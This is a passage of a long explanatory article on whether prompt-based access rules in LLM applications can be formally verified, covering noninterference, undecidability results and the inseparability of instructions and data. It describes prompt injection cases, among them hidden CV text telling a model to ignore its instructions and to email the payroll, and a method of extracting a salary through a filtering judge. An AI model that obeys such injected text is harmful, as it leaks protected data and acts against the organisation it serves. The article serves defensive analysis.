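# Formal verification of prompt security

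## Access rules written in prompts, and what a proof about them must say

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a computer system has a stated property. Engineers use it on processors, cryptographic code and parts of operating systems, where even a rare fault can do serious damage. Prompt security concerns a newer kind of system, applications that rely on large language models. These models are programs that continue text and take instructions in ordinary language. The developer of such an application writes a system prompt, which the application places before the user's text. The prompt often includes prompt-based access rules, which are sentences stating who may see or do what. These rules work only if the model follows them.

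Researchers disagree about whether it is possible to prove that a model will comply. Some argue that logic, or the looseness of natural language, rules out a proof. Others try to verify the neural network itself or bound the probability of a violation. Still others would translate the rules into logic, or prove something about the surrounding software instead of the model. They use "comply" in different senses, so a specific example helps.

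Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that answers questions about pay and leave. Its system prompt contains the rule that HR managers may see any salary, employees may see only their own, and contractors may see none. This rule is a small access-control policy, which specifies who may perform which actions on which data. In a conventional payroll program, a few lines of code check the requester's role before the database releases a record, and those lines run the same way whatever the requester types. In the staff assistant, the rule and the salary records are both part of the text that the model reads.

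### One sequence of tokens

An application joins the system prompt, the user's message and the documents it retrieves end to end, then cuts the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) writes this step as z = concat(I, O), where I is the trusted instructions and O is untrusted material such as web pages, emails and tool output. The language model receives only z, with no separate input for each source.

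The network uses z to compute, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The application draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. So the model returns a probability distribution over answers, and the text on the screen is one draw from it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a function from a prompt and a context to a distribution over responses.

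Developers try to mark the boundaries by putting documents between delimiters or adding a sentence telling the model to treat what follows as data. Alpay and Alpay explain why this falls short of a boundary in the programmer's sense. In a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, attention layers update the representation of each token with a weighted mixture of other tokens. A delimiter adds a few tokens to the mixture, but nothing in the arithmetic forces the weights between the untrusted passage and the answer to zero. Training often teaches the model to treat the passage as data, but someone would have to establish that the model behaves this way.

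Prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an authorised instruction, exploits the gap. For example, a contractor might type that HR has suspended the salary rule for today. The attacker need not talk to the assistant. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiting system that asks a model to score CVs. One CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection.

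David C's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and for years attackers typed SQL commands into web forms and saw the database run them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data so that the database never interprets data as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent safeguard because they only ever predict the next token. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as programmers can mitigate SQL injection. He would rather treat it as a case of the "confused deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged party induces to misuse its privileges. The staff assistant fits this description because it can read the whole payroll, and the contractor, who cannot, needs only words to use its access.

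### Testing and proof

A careful company would test the assistant before release. Its testers might log in as contractors, send a few thousand messages and search the replies for salaries. One disclosure would refute the claim that the rule holds, but finding none would not prove it. Alpay and Alpay planted marker strings in documents and searched the output of two small models for them. They acknowledge that a marker in the output proves a leak, but its absence proves nothing general, because the search would miss a paraphrase. Testers can also try only a tiny fraction of the possible messages, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different messages of twenty tokens.

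A low failure rate is good enough in much of engineering, but not in security, where attackers look for inputs that cause failures. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical gatekeeper that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, leaving 1% for an attacker to exploit. They compare it with the processor setting that prevents data from being run as code. That setting would be a poor basis for memory protection if it worked only with some probability.

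A proof would cover the unsent messages too, but it needs a specification, which states exactly what property to prove, and a mathematical description of the system. The theorem is about the description, so it holds for the running software only as far as the description matches it. If the description leaves out the email tool, the theorem doesn't cover email.

A program called a verifier usually does the proving. It can err by confirming a property that is false or by failing to confirm one that is true. A verifier that never makes the first error is sound, and one that never makes the second is complete. Neither soundness nor completeness is enough on its own, since a verifier could be sound by rejecting every property, which is useless, or complete by accepting every property, which is dangerous. Designers of security tools often give up completeness and accept some false alarms, but an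 unsound verifier can't guarantee that the properties it confirms are true.

Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that any of this applies to language models. They write that one cannot prove that a model will always enforce a policy correctly, and they call provable defence on such a foundation "a challenging—perhaps impossible—task". One of their reasons is that models are random. This seems weaker than their other reasons, because mathematicians often prove things about random processes, and a specification can include probabilities. Their other reasons are that the network is opaque and that attackers can search its continuous internal space for inputs that look harmless.

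They also raise the problem of where specifications come from. A user may ask an agent to comment on an issue in a software project and, a minute later, to summarise the same issue. The two tasks need different permissions, and nobody wrote either set down beforehand. The staff assistant is an easier case because its rule is fixed before anyone logs in. If the assistant can't be proved to follow its rule, a proof for the agent is unlikely.

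### The salary rule as an equation

The specification of the salary rule must do more than forbid answers to a contractor that contain a salary. "She earns slightly more than the team lead" contains no figure but still reveals something about her salary, as does a refusal that becomes more apologetic as the salary rises. Fairoze and colleagues found that models which refuse to state a secret still give ordinary answers from which an outsider can reconstruct it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), the experimenters gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a short story, and the stories' themes and word choices revealed the word. When given a stronger instruction to avoid any imagery connected with the word, most models avoided it so thoroughly that guesses at the word came out worse than chance, which meant that the missing imagery was also a clue.

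Computer security has a notion that catches all of these, noninterference: changing the protected data must not change what an unauthorised observer sees. For the staff assistant it takes the following form. For every input u from a user without clearance for a record, for any two values r and r′ that the record could hold, and for every possible answer,

P(answer | prompt, u, r) = P(answer | prompt, u, r′)

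P is the probability that the model produces a particular answer, and the vertical bar means "given". The word "prompt" stands for the system prompt, which contains the salary rule and stays fixed. The letter u stands for everything that arrives with the request: the user's words, the user's login role, and any other documents in the context. The letter r stands for the content of the protected record, for example that Ana earns 58,000, and r′ stands for different content, for example that she earns 72,000. The two sides differ only in the record, so the equation requires a contractor's chance of receiving any given answer to be the same whether Ana earns 58,000 or 72,000.

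This requirement is strict. Suppose the assistant always refuses the contractor, but begins the refusal with "Unfortunately" in 30% of runs when Ana earns 58,000 and in 34% when she earns 72,000. No human reader would notice the difference, but the equation fails, and someone who sent the question a couple of thousand times and counted the refusals that begin this way could usually tell which salary is real.

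An assistant that tells every contractor that Ana earns 58,000, whatever her record contains, satisfies the equation even if 58,000 is correct, because its answer carries no information about the record. No single conversation can show a violation on its own, because the property compares what happened with what would have happened had the salary been different. An assistant that answers every question with "no" also satisfies the equation, since noninterference requires secrecy but not usefulness.

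Real policies often need a looser rule. If contractors may see the department's total wage bill, some answers should depend on Ana's salary, but the equation forbids them. Alpay and Alpay allow such exceptions by specifying which information the policy lets through. Their definition requires only that two situations which agree on that information lead to nearly the same behaviour, with a gap in probability of at most a small number ε.

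Their definition also differs from the salary equation in what it varies. They hold the trusted instructions fixed, vary the attacker's text, and ask whether the attacker can make a forbidden event more likely. The salary equation holds the text fixed and varies the secret. Suppose an HR manager asks the assistant to summarise a CV, and hidden text in the CV tells the assistant to email the payroll to an outside address. The manager has clearance for every salary, so the equation places no condition on this input, and the assistant can satisfy it and still email the payroll. An assistant that can send email therefore needs a specification of what untrusted text may cause as well as one of what contractors may learn.

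### Four claims about one prompt

A claim that a prompt is "verified" can mean any of four things. In all four, "the model obeys" is shorthand for a property of the model's answers.

The most modest claim is that the instructions are consistent. This depends only on the instructions themselves, so a checker can test it without running a language model, provided that someone has first stated them precisely. An HR manager is presumably also an employee, so "employees may see only their own" contradicts the access that the rule has just given HR managers. Human readers assume an exception without noticing. A contractor who stands in for an HR manager on leave is a harder case, and two readers might disagree about it. Until someone decides what the contractor may see, nobody can say what obeying the rule would mean in that case. Even a consistent rule may have no effect on what the model does.

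The next claim is that the model obeys the instructions for one given input. If the input u is the contractor's message "What does Ana earn?", the claim is that the equation holds for that u. Running the assistant once can't establish this, because it gives only one sample from the distribution. Someone with access to the network can read the probabilities directly, which is much better, but the equation applies to whole answers, and the number of possible answers grows with every token. The check must also cover every possible salary. If Ana's pay could be any whole number from 20,000 to 200,000, a full check compares one reference value with 180,000 others. This is possible in principle, but it is a lot of work for a single message.

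The claim that the model obeys for every input is far stronger, and it is what most people want from a guarantee. These inputs include role-play, other languages, text in code and long documents with an instruction in the middle. Tests of how often models break their instructions give evidence about the inputs tested. Proving the claim for all inputs requires reasoning about the network as a mathematical object, because there are too many inputs to check one by one.

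The last claim is that the whole system enforces the instructions. It covers the login, the retrieval of records, the model, the tools and the logs together, and P now ranges over everything the contractor can observe, including response times and error messages. The model's obedience is neither sufficient nor necessary for this claim to hold. Even if the model always obeys, the data is exposed if the application writes the model's full context to a log that contractors can open. Conversely, if the application never places Ana's record in a contractor's session, the model cannot disclose it, whether or not it follows instructions. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a theorem to this effect: if the output depends only on the authorised part of the data, two data sets that agree on that part yield equal output distributions. The paper describes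 this as "a sufficient architecture, not an automatic property of a language model". It adds that the rules about what to admit can themselves be incomplete or mistaken, so the theorem would not catch a faulty permission table.

### "The model is never the control"

Companies are, in effect, already choosing between these claims. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, a report from September 2026, describes guidance for firms that run AI agents. Its lead authors are Gee Rittenhouse, who oversees several security products at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, and Eric Johnson, a fellow at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. They discuss a case almost identical to the staff assistant, an agent whose system prompt tells it to show users only what they have clearance to see. Prompts, they write, can be "bypassed,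 ignored, or overridden", and "The model is never the control." They recommend that the application limit each query to the user's permissions before the model receives any data, and refuse every tool call that no policy expressly allows.

The press report appears to be based on a chapter in the eBook of the SANS 2026 Cloud Security Exchange, an online event. Rittenhouse announces such a chapter in his AWS post *Agentic security*. The post gives the same figures as the report (80% of organisations have adopted AI, 10% govern it) and the same warning against any component that combines access to sensitive data, a channel to the outside and exposure to untrusted content. He also distrusts the model because, as a tester would recognise, the same prompt can lead to a compliant response on one request and a violation on the next.

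AWS has a commercial interest in this advice. It sponsored its session at the event, as the SANS Institute discloses, and it sells a service that enforces policies in Cedar, one of the two policy tools the guidance recommends. But others with no such product give the same advice. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software vulnerabilities, warns developers against using the system prompt as a security control, and David C recommends deterministic safeguards outside the model.

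AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a summary of its response to a January 2026 inquiry by the US standards institute NIST, gives priority to deterministic controls outside the model, because a model cannot reliably enforce the access boundaries it is given. But the post also says that specialised AI agents might replace some of those controls over time, so even AWS perhaps does not rule out leaving some enforcement to models. Controls outside the model can fail too. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher and OWASP contributor whose talk appears in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), described attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands the attack needed.

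This seems to be sound advice for companies. It rests on known attacks and on how models read their input, and companies can follow it before anyone settles what a proof could achieve. But it does not show that a proof of the model's obedience is impossible, and the more careful authors don't claim that it does. David C writes that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated, and Christodorescu and colleagues qualify their claim with "perhaps". Justifying the word "cannot" would take a different kind of argument, one from logic.

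## The view that no finite set of rules can be proven complete

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (IEEE Security & Privacy, May 2026), Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, extends to AI systems a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel proved that no finite set of mathematical rules is enough to derive every true mathematical statement. Vassilev concludes that the guardrails around a language model must also have gaps, because they too are a finite set of rules. In a NIST announcement, he says that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts."

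If Vassilev is right, no company can prove that its staff assistant will withstand every message a contractor might type, whatever system prompt and filters it uses. He uses "guardrails" to mean everything from cleaning training data to filtering the model's answers. An organisation's policy divides prompts into acceptable ones, which the system should process, and unacceptable ones, which it should block. He also argues that the ambiguity of human language gives attackers endless ways to disguise a request, but his formal proof does not use this argument.

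### The proof

Vassilev's preprint of the same title (2025) sets out the proof in full. It starts from a checker, C(T, p), a program that takes a statement T and a proposed proof p. The checker returns 1 if and only if T is true and p is a valid proof of it. Vassilev uses Gödel's theorem in a form taken from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin: for every such checker, there is a true statement T for which no p makes C(T, p) equal 1.

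Chaitin's statements are about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of text. Every string has a program that prints it, if only one that contains the whole string. Regular strings have much shorter programs. For example, a single line of code can print a million zeros. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself.

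Vassilev applies this to forbidden prompts. He argues first that there are infinitely many of them. If there were only finitely many, one could take the longest and put a harmless sentence about the weather in front of it, followed by "Ignore this." The result would be longer and still forbidden, which is a contradiction. He then picks a whole number n and considers, for a forbidden prompt x, the statement

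T: every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n.

Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each of them outputs at most one prompt. So T is true for all but finitely many forbidden prompts.

The next step is to write a search program. For i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it pairs every forbidden prompt of length up to i with every possible proof of length up to i and runs the checker on each pair. If the checker accepts a proof of T for some x, the search program prints x and stops. The number n appears only once in the program's text, where it takes up about log₂ n bits, and the rest of the text has a fixed length. The program's length is therefore O(log n), meaning it grows no faster than a multiple of log n. For example, if n is a million, it takes up 20 bits, and if the rest of the program takes up 50,000 bits, the whole program is 50,020 bits long.

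If the search succeeded, a program of 50,020 bits would have printed a prompt x, while the checker would have accepted a proof that every program printing x is longer than a million bits. This can't happen, because the checker accepts only true statements. So the search never succeeds, and the checker accepts no proof of T for any forbidden prompt, even though T is true for infinitely many of them. This is Vassilev's Theorem 2, from which he infers that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy".

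Real models have a context window, a maximum amount of text that they can take in at once, so only finitely many prompts fit. Vassilev's Theorem 3 repeats the search over this finite set, with two cases. In the first, some forbidden prompt has no program of length n or less that prints it, and the argument works as before. In the second, every forbidden prompt has such a program, so T is false for all of them and the checker never accepts it. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied here too. This seems to be a mistake, because the theorem is supposed to establish that there is a truth the checker can't confirm, and a false T is not one. The proof can be repaired by choosing an n greater than the length of the search program but small enough that some forbidden prompt in the window needs a program longer than n. A window of a million tokens, or roughly four million characters, leaves plenty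 of room for such an n.

### Whether an evading prompt follows

With that repair, the theorems look correct. The problem is the step from the theorems to the evading prompt. T is about how short a program that prints x can be, and a guard can block x without that information. Before the proof, Vassilev gives a different example of T, "x is an adversarial prompt that Π deems unacceptable", where Π is the policy. A guard might well have a problem if a statement of that kind were true and unprovable, but the proof never shows that any such statement is unprovable.

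The search program even presupposes the opposite, because it must be able to tell which prompts are forbidden in order to go through every forbidden prompt up to a given length. A program that can do this is already a perfect filter. Searching all prompts would avoid this difficulty and the theorem would still hold, but the policy would then play no part in it. In his Theorem 4, Vassilev applies the same proof to the set of all prompts and concludes that there are truths AI systems can never prove. By the same reasoning, there are infinitely many harmless prompts whose complexity nobody can prove.

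Suppose the company blocks every message to the assistant. No prompt evades this guard, yet Theorem 2 still applies to the system, since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts and no proof of T for any of them. So the theorem can't imply that some prompt gets through.

Vassilev could answer that such a system isn't aligned by his definition, which requires it to process acceptable prompts, but his proof never uses that requirement. The same point holds for a more useful guard. Suppose it admits only messages that match, letter for letter, one of 500 questions on a fixed list, such as "How many days of leave do I have left?", and blocks everything else. Someone at the company can read all 500 and confirm that none is forbidden. If the policy is that contractors may ask these questions and nothing else, the guard enforces it perfectly. The guard would have to check everything that reaches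 the model, including retrieved documents, or an injection could arrive through them. Vassilev points out that a policy has far fewer rules than there are possible prompts, but a single rule can cover any number of prompts, as "block everything else" does here.

An impossibility proof about guards must therefore assume that the guard lets useful things through. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) state such an assumption openly in *The Defense Trilemma*. They study wrappers, functions that rewrite each prompt before the model receives it. They assume that a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and that it is continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites. They model danger as a score that varies smoothly over a connected space of prompts, with a threshold between safe and unsafe. Some safe prompts lie arbitrarily close to the threshold, and the wrapper leaves them all unchanged.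 By continuity, it must also leave unchanged some prompt exactly on the threshold, so it can't make every prompt strictly safe. The theorem fails if the wrapper may change safe prompts, because it can then replace every prompt with the same safe one. Bhatt and colleagues note that every user would then get the same response. They also exempt hard blocklists, which aren't continuous.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Vassilev. Press coverage, such as Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), repeated his conclusion without testing the step that leads to it. His practical advice is sensible whether or not the conclusion holds, because the record of successful attacks is enough to justify it. In the NIST announcement, he recommends that organisations have their own testers attack the system constantly, update the guardrails frequently,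 and plan how to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, so that finding a new exploit takes more resources than attackers have.

### When a perfect guard exists

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a technical report by Amer, Kinczel and Long (November 2026), comes close to testing Vassilev's claim, although its review of related work doesn't mention him. They consider a guard that inspects a model's outputs. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden strings and suppose the model could output any finite string. A policy is decidable if some program always finishes and correctly answers whether a given string is forbidden. Their main theorem is that a perfect guard, one that blocks all forbidden outputs and allows all others, exists exactly when the policy is decidable.

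A perfect guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable, because a program that decides the policy can serve as the guard, and any perfect guard decides the policy. The theorem also states that if the policy is undecidable, every guard misclassifies infinitely many outputs. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could list them as exceptions and obtain a perfect guard.

Whether a perfect guard exists depends on the policy. A ban on a list of phrases and a rule that no answer to a contractor may contain the digits of a salary are both decidable, since a program can compare the strings. Amer and colleagues prove that some other policies are undecidable, including a ban on all false sentences of arithmetic and a ban on all programs that would perform a harmful action when run.

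A guard can block everything an undecidable policy forbids, but it must then also block infinitely many outputs the policy permits. A designer can thus keep soundness by giving up completeness. Undecidability therefore doesn't force a guard to let dangerous outputs through, though Vassilev concludes the opposite.

The theorem doesn't establish how often a guard must err. For any fixed pattern of use, Amer and colleagues show that some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones as rarely as one likes, although no general recipe produces that guard. Any model that stops after a fixed number of tokens has a finite set of forbidden outputs, so a perfect guard exists for every policy, if only as a gigantic lookup table.

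Their theorem also doesn't cover the kind of secrecy the salary equation requires. That equation compares the probabilities of answers under two different salaries, so it can't be expressed as a set of forbidden strings.

### Rice's theorem and the gatekeeper

The results about programs go back to Alan Turing, who proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program D could. We could then write a program P that runs D on P's own code, loops forever if D outputs "stops", and stops if D outputs "runs forever". D would be wrong about P, so D can't exist.

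In 1953 Henry Rice extended this from stopping to behaviour in general. For any program M, one can write a new program with the instruction "run M without showing anything, then email the payroll to a stranger". The new program emails the payroll exactly when M stops, so a verifier that could tell whether any given program ever emails the payroll would solve Turing's problem. Rice's theorem states that the same holds for every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the theorem covers behaviour and not the program's text. A verifier can easily decide, for example, whether a program's description has at most 100 states.

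The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, but people can still prove things about individual programs. Amer and colleagues cite an operating-system kernel that engineers have formally verified. The company with the staff assistant needs a proof about only one system.

Rice's theorem bears more directly on AI agents that write and run code, because a gatekeeper may have to judge any program the agent submits. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a gatekeeper that reads each program before it runs. The gatekeeper has one finite rulebook for programs it may allow and another for programs it must refuse, and every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. He asks whether both rulebooks can be complete for each of three requirements: never perform a forbidden action, never let the output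 depend on a secret, and always answer eventually.

Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can't have a complete rulebook of safe programs, though it can have one of violations. If a program performs the forbidden action, watching it will eventually reveal this, but a program that has behaved well for a thousand steps may still misbehave on the next. He gives the example of a program that searches for an even number greater than two that isn't the sum of two primes and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been unable to prove or refute.

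Neither set of rules can be complete for secrecy. His definition resembles the salary equation. It requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two values the secret has. Some violations are easy to confirm, such as when the two reports show different numbers. But if one run has published a line and the other has published nothing, the second run may just be slow, and waiting for any finite time can't prove that it will never publish.

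He also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook misses. The program searches for a proof of its own safety that the rulebook would accept, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't contain such a proof, because the proof would make the program unsafe. So the search never ends, and the program is safe but not covered by the rulebook. The program is only about as long as the rulebook's checking code. This argument succeeds where Vassilev's doesn't, because the unprovable statement is itself about safety. Here too, a sound rulebook errs by refusing something harmless.

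Pérez-Acle thinks gatekeeping is still possible. A gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program, only to have a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing forbidden. Such lists exist, like the 500 questions. The checker for eBPF, a type of small program that extends an operating system's kernel, works this way, admitting only programs it can prove safe. In his simulations with 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps was enough to catch them all. However, random programs are a poor model of an attacker, and programs he wrote to defeat a particular checker succeeded every time unless the checker ran them for the full time allowed.

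### Building from proven parts

Even if no method can judge every possible system, engineers can choose to build only systems that come with a proof. Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose this in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), and a peer-reviewed version appeared in Scientific Reports as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They accept that, by Rice's theorem, no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. But an engineer can start from a finite set of components that provably have some property and combine them only by operations that provably preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

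The main example Melo and colleagues give is halting. A neural network always finishes because it has a finite number of layers, made of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear functions that each take a fixed time. A language model might in principle produce tokens forever, so developers stop it after a fixed number. An agent that calls the model in a loop could also run forever, so they would add a counter or some other mechanism that forces it to reach a final state. Once a system always halts and its input has a fixed length of L bits, one can check its output on all 2^L inputs, so alignment becomes decidable.

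Halting is easy to build up from parts, but the salary rule is much harder. Nobody would know how to judge whether an addition or a multiplication is "salary-safe", and the paper offers no set of operations that preserves secrecy when combined. The paper acknowledges that halting makes a system's alignment decidable but doesn't make the system aligned.

Checking each answer as it is produced takes less work than checking every possible input. A judge, a program that always finishes, tests each answer and replaces any that fails with a harmless dummy answer, so the final output always passes the test. This works for properties of single answers, but it can reveal secrets. Suppose the judge rejects any answer to a contractor that contains Ana's true salary. The contractor asks the assistant to repeat the number 58,000. If the number comes back, Ana earns something else, and if the dummy answer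 comes back, she earns 58,000. The contractor can find the salary by trying one number after another, even though every answer they see has passed the judge's test.

Gumbau Mezquita objects to Melo and colleagues on other grounds. He grants that a finite system that always halts is decidable, but argues that this gives a guarantee for only one configuration at one moment. A general AI that modifies itself would need a guarantee for every configuration it might become, and he argues that no algorithm can provide one. This is a serious objection for systems that rewrite their own code. But the staff assistant's model stays fixed until someone updates it, so the company would need a new proof after each update. His theorem doesn't rule that out, though it may be expensive.

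### Undecidable and infeasible

A problem is undecidable if no program can solve every instance of it, even with unlimited time and memory. It is infeasible if a program could solve it, but only with more time or memory than anyone will ever have. Whether a fixed model with a finite context window obeys a precisely stated rule is decidable in principle, because a program could check every possible input.

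A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000^1,000, or 10^5000, different inputs of 1,000 tokens. A computer checking a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them. Current models accept far longer inputs, of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Vassilev makes the same point about real context windows and writes that Earth doesn't have enough resources to test every input. This is correct as a claim about exhaustive testing, and it doesn't depend on Gödel's results.

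Pérez-Acle shows that such a search can't always be shortened. If every program must stop after T steps, a gatekeeper can decide whether a program misbehaves by running it for T steps. Reading the code isn't always faster, because a program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. A gatekeeper that answers well before T steps are up will be wrong about this program, so any gatekeeper that is always right must take close to T steps on some programs. Since a machine with m bits of memory can be in 2^m different states, a full check can take up to about 2^m steps.

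Mathematicians often prove statements without checking every case. For example, they can prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even without testing each pair. Similarly, 10^5000 inputs are too many to check one by one, but a proof might be able to cover many of them at once. How hard such a proof is to find depends on the structure of the network.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study this for transformer encoders. An encoder reads a whole text and returns a verdict such as "accept" or "reject", so it could serve as a guard classifier, a separate model that labels prompts as allowed or forbidden. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a given encoder accepts any text at all. Verification reduces to questions of this form. For example, to prove that a guard never accepts a message containing a certain pattern, one must show that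 no message both contains the pattern and is accepted.

Satisfiability has been proven undecidable for a broad class of encoders that theorists commonly study, in which texts can have any length and the arithmetic is exact. It remains undecidable if the arithmetic's precision grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. Therefore, no automatic method can be both sound and complete for all such encoders.

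The problem becomes decidable under more realistic assumptions. If texts have a maximum length, it is decidable for the reason already given. It is also decidable with no limit on length if the encoder uses fixed-width arithmetic, which stores each number in a fixed number of bits, as real computers do. With b bits there are only 2^b different numbers, so the network can store only a limited amount of information, and information about a token's position must eventually repeat. Sälzer and colleagues compare the effect to a limit on length.

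Two standard classes of problems describe how hard the decidable cases are. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Satisfiability for texts of up to n tokens is in NP if writing down n takes n symbols, because one can check a proposed text by running the encoder on it and seeing whether the encoder accepts. NEXPTIME is the corresponding class for checks that may take exponential time, so that making the problem slightly larger can double the work. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates efficiently into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

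With a limit on length, satisfiability is NP-complete if the limit is written as a row of n marks, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is written in binary, where a limit of a million takes only 20 digits. With fixed-width arithmetic and no length limit, satisfiability is NEXPTIME-hard for encoders that may represent positions in arbitrary ways. If the encoders represent positions periodically, as many practical models do, the problem is in NEXPTIME, but no matching lower bound is given. NP-complete problems have no known polynomial-time method, and NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have none.

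These results describe worst cases. The encoders they cover include some designed to encode hard puzzles, and a guard trained on ordinary messages might be easier to verify. However, the model behind the staff assistant also generates text, and Sälzer and colleagues chose encoders partly because almost every such question is undecidable for the more expressive design that adds a text-generating part. Their theorems apply to methods that are both sound and complete, so a sound verifier that sometimes fails to reach an answer is still possible. Practical tools for neural networks usually accept this limitation. Both the exhaustive check and the satisfiability problem also require someone to specify which messages and answers count as violations, in terms a program can evaluate.

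## The view that natural language itself blocks a proof

The staff assistant's salary rule is in English, and so are the questions, emails and CVs the model receives with it. Some researchers think the use of natural language alone prevents a proof, whether or not Gödel-style arguments succeed. In their view, commands and data arrive as the same kind of text, the text often doesn't settle whether an action is allowed, and words such as "confidential" have no agreed formal meaning. Solving one of these problems would not solve the others.

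### The grammar of SQL

SQL is a useful comparison because programmers there can keep commands and data apart. Suppose a leave-booking program builds its query by pasting whatever the user types between two quotation marks:

SELECT days_left FROM leave WHERE name = '...'

If the user types Ana, the database looks up Ana. If the user types Ana' OR 'a'='a, the first quotation mark ends the name early and the rest becomes part of the command. The condition now means "the name is Ana, or a equals a", which is true of every record, so the database returns them all.

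With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with an empty slot in place of the name. SQL has a formal grammar, a finite set of rules that determines which parts of a text are commands and which are values. The database applies this grammar to the command before it puts the name into the slot as a value. Given the same odd text, the database now looks for an employee called "Ana' OR 'a'='a" and finds nobody.

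This argument covers every possible input, with no need to check any of them, because the database works out the structure of the command before it uses the input. The argument guarantees only that the user's text can't become a command. The program might still look up the wrong person's record.

English has no grammar that separates commands from data. "Forward this to payroll" is a command when the HR manager types it and data when it appears in a CV. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) contains a theorem about systems that send trusted instructions and untrusted content to a model in a single stream, and that rely only on the text and the model's own computation to tell commands from data. In such a system, an attacker can write something that the model has a non-zero probability of treating as a trusted instruction.

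Almost any behaviour has non-zero probability, because language models usually compute their probabilities with softmax, a formula that gives every token at least a tiny chance. The theorem rules out only a deterministic guarantee, and the paper claims no more than that. The failure rate could still be as low as one in a trillion.

### The inseparability theorem

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue at greater length that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible inside a standard transformer, however it is trained.

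Their theorem is about a property they call semantic-faithful control. It applies to a model's decisions about whether to refuse, whether to call a tool, which policy to follow and whether to write something to memory. Two untrusted texts count as equivalent if they have the same meaning for the task. For example, a question in ordinary letters is equivalent to the same question in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, and to the same question with a meaningless string at the end. The property requires that for every trusted prompt s and every two equivalent texts u and u′,

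P(decision | s, u) = P(decision | s, u′)

This equation has the same form as the salary equation, but it varies the wording instead of the protected record. A model may refuse a request because of its content, but not because of the attacker's spelling.

The proof begins with the problem of recovering where a text came from. Suppose a program receives only the model's internal representation of some text and must guess whether the text was trusted. If both origins are equally likely, the best possible guess is wrong with probability

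(1 − TV) / 2

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of representations that trusted and untrusted text produce. It is half the sum, over all representations, of the absolute difference between each representation's two probabilities. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

For example, suppose there are only three possible representations, A, B and C. Trusted text produces them in 70%, 20% and 10% of cases, and untrusted text in 10%, 20% and 70%. The differences are 0.6, 0 and 0.6, so TV is half their sum, 0.6, and the error is (1 − 0.6)/2, or 20%. The best strategy is to guess "trusted" for A and "untrusted" for C, and to toss a coin for B. For trusted text, this guess is wrong in the 10% of cases that produce C and in half of the 20% that produce B, or 20% in total. The error rate for untrusted text is the same.

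The error is zero only if the representations never overlap. They overlap at the network's input, because the model turns each token into the same list of numbers regardless of who wrote it. Pant and colleagues used the tokenizers of three models to compare system prompts with users' messages, and found that 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in the prompts also appeared in the messages.

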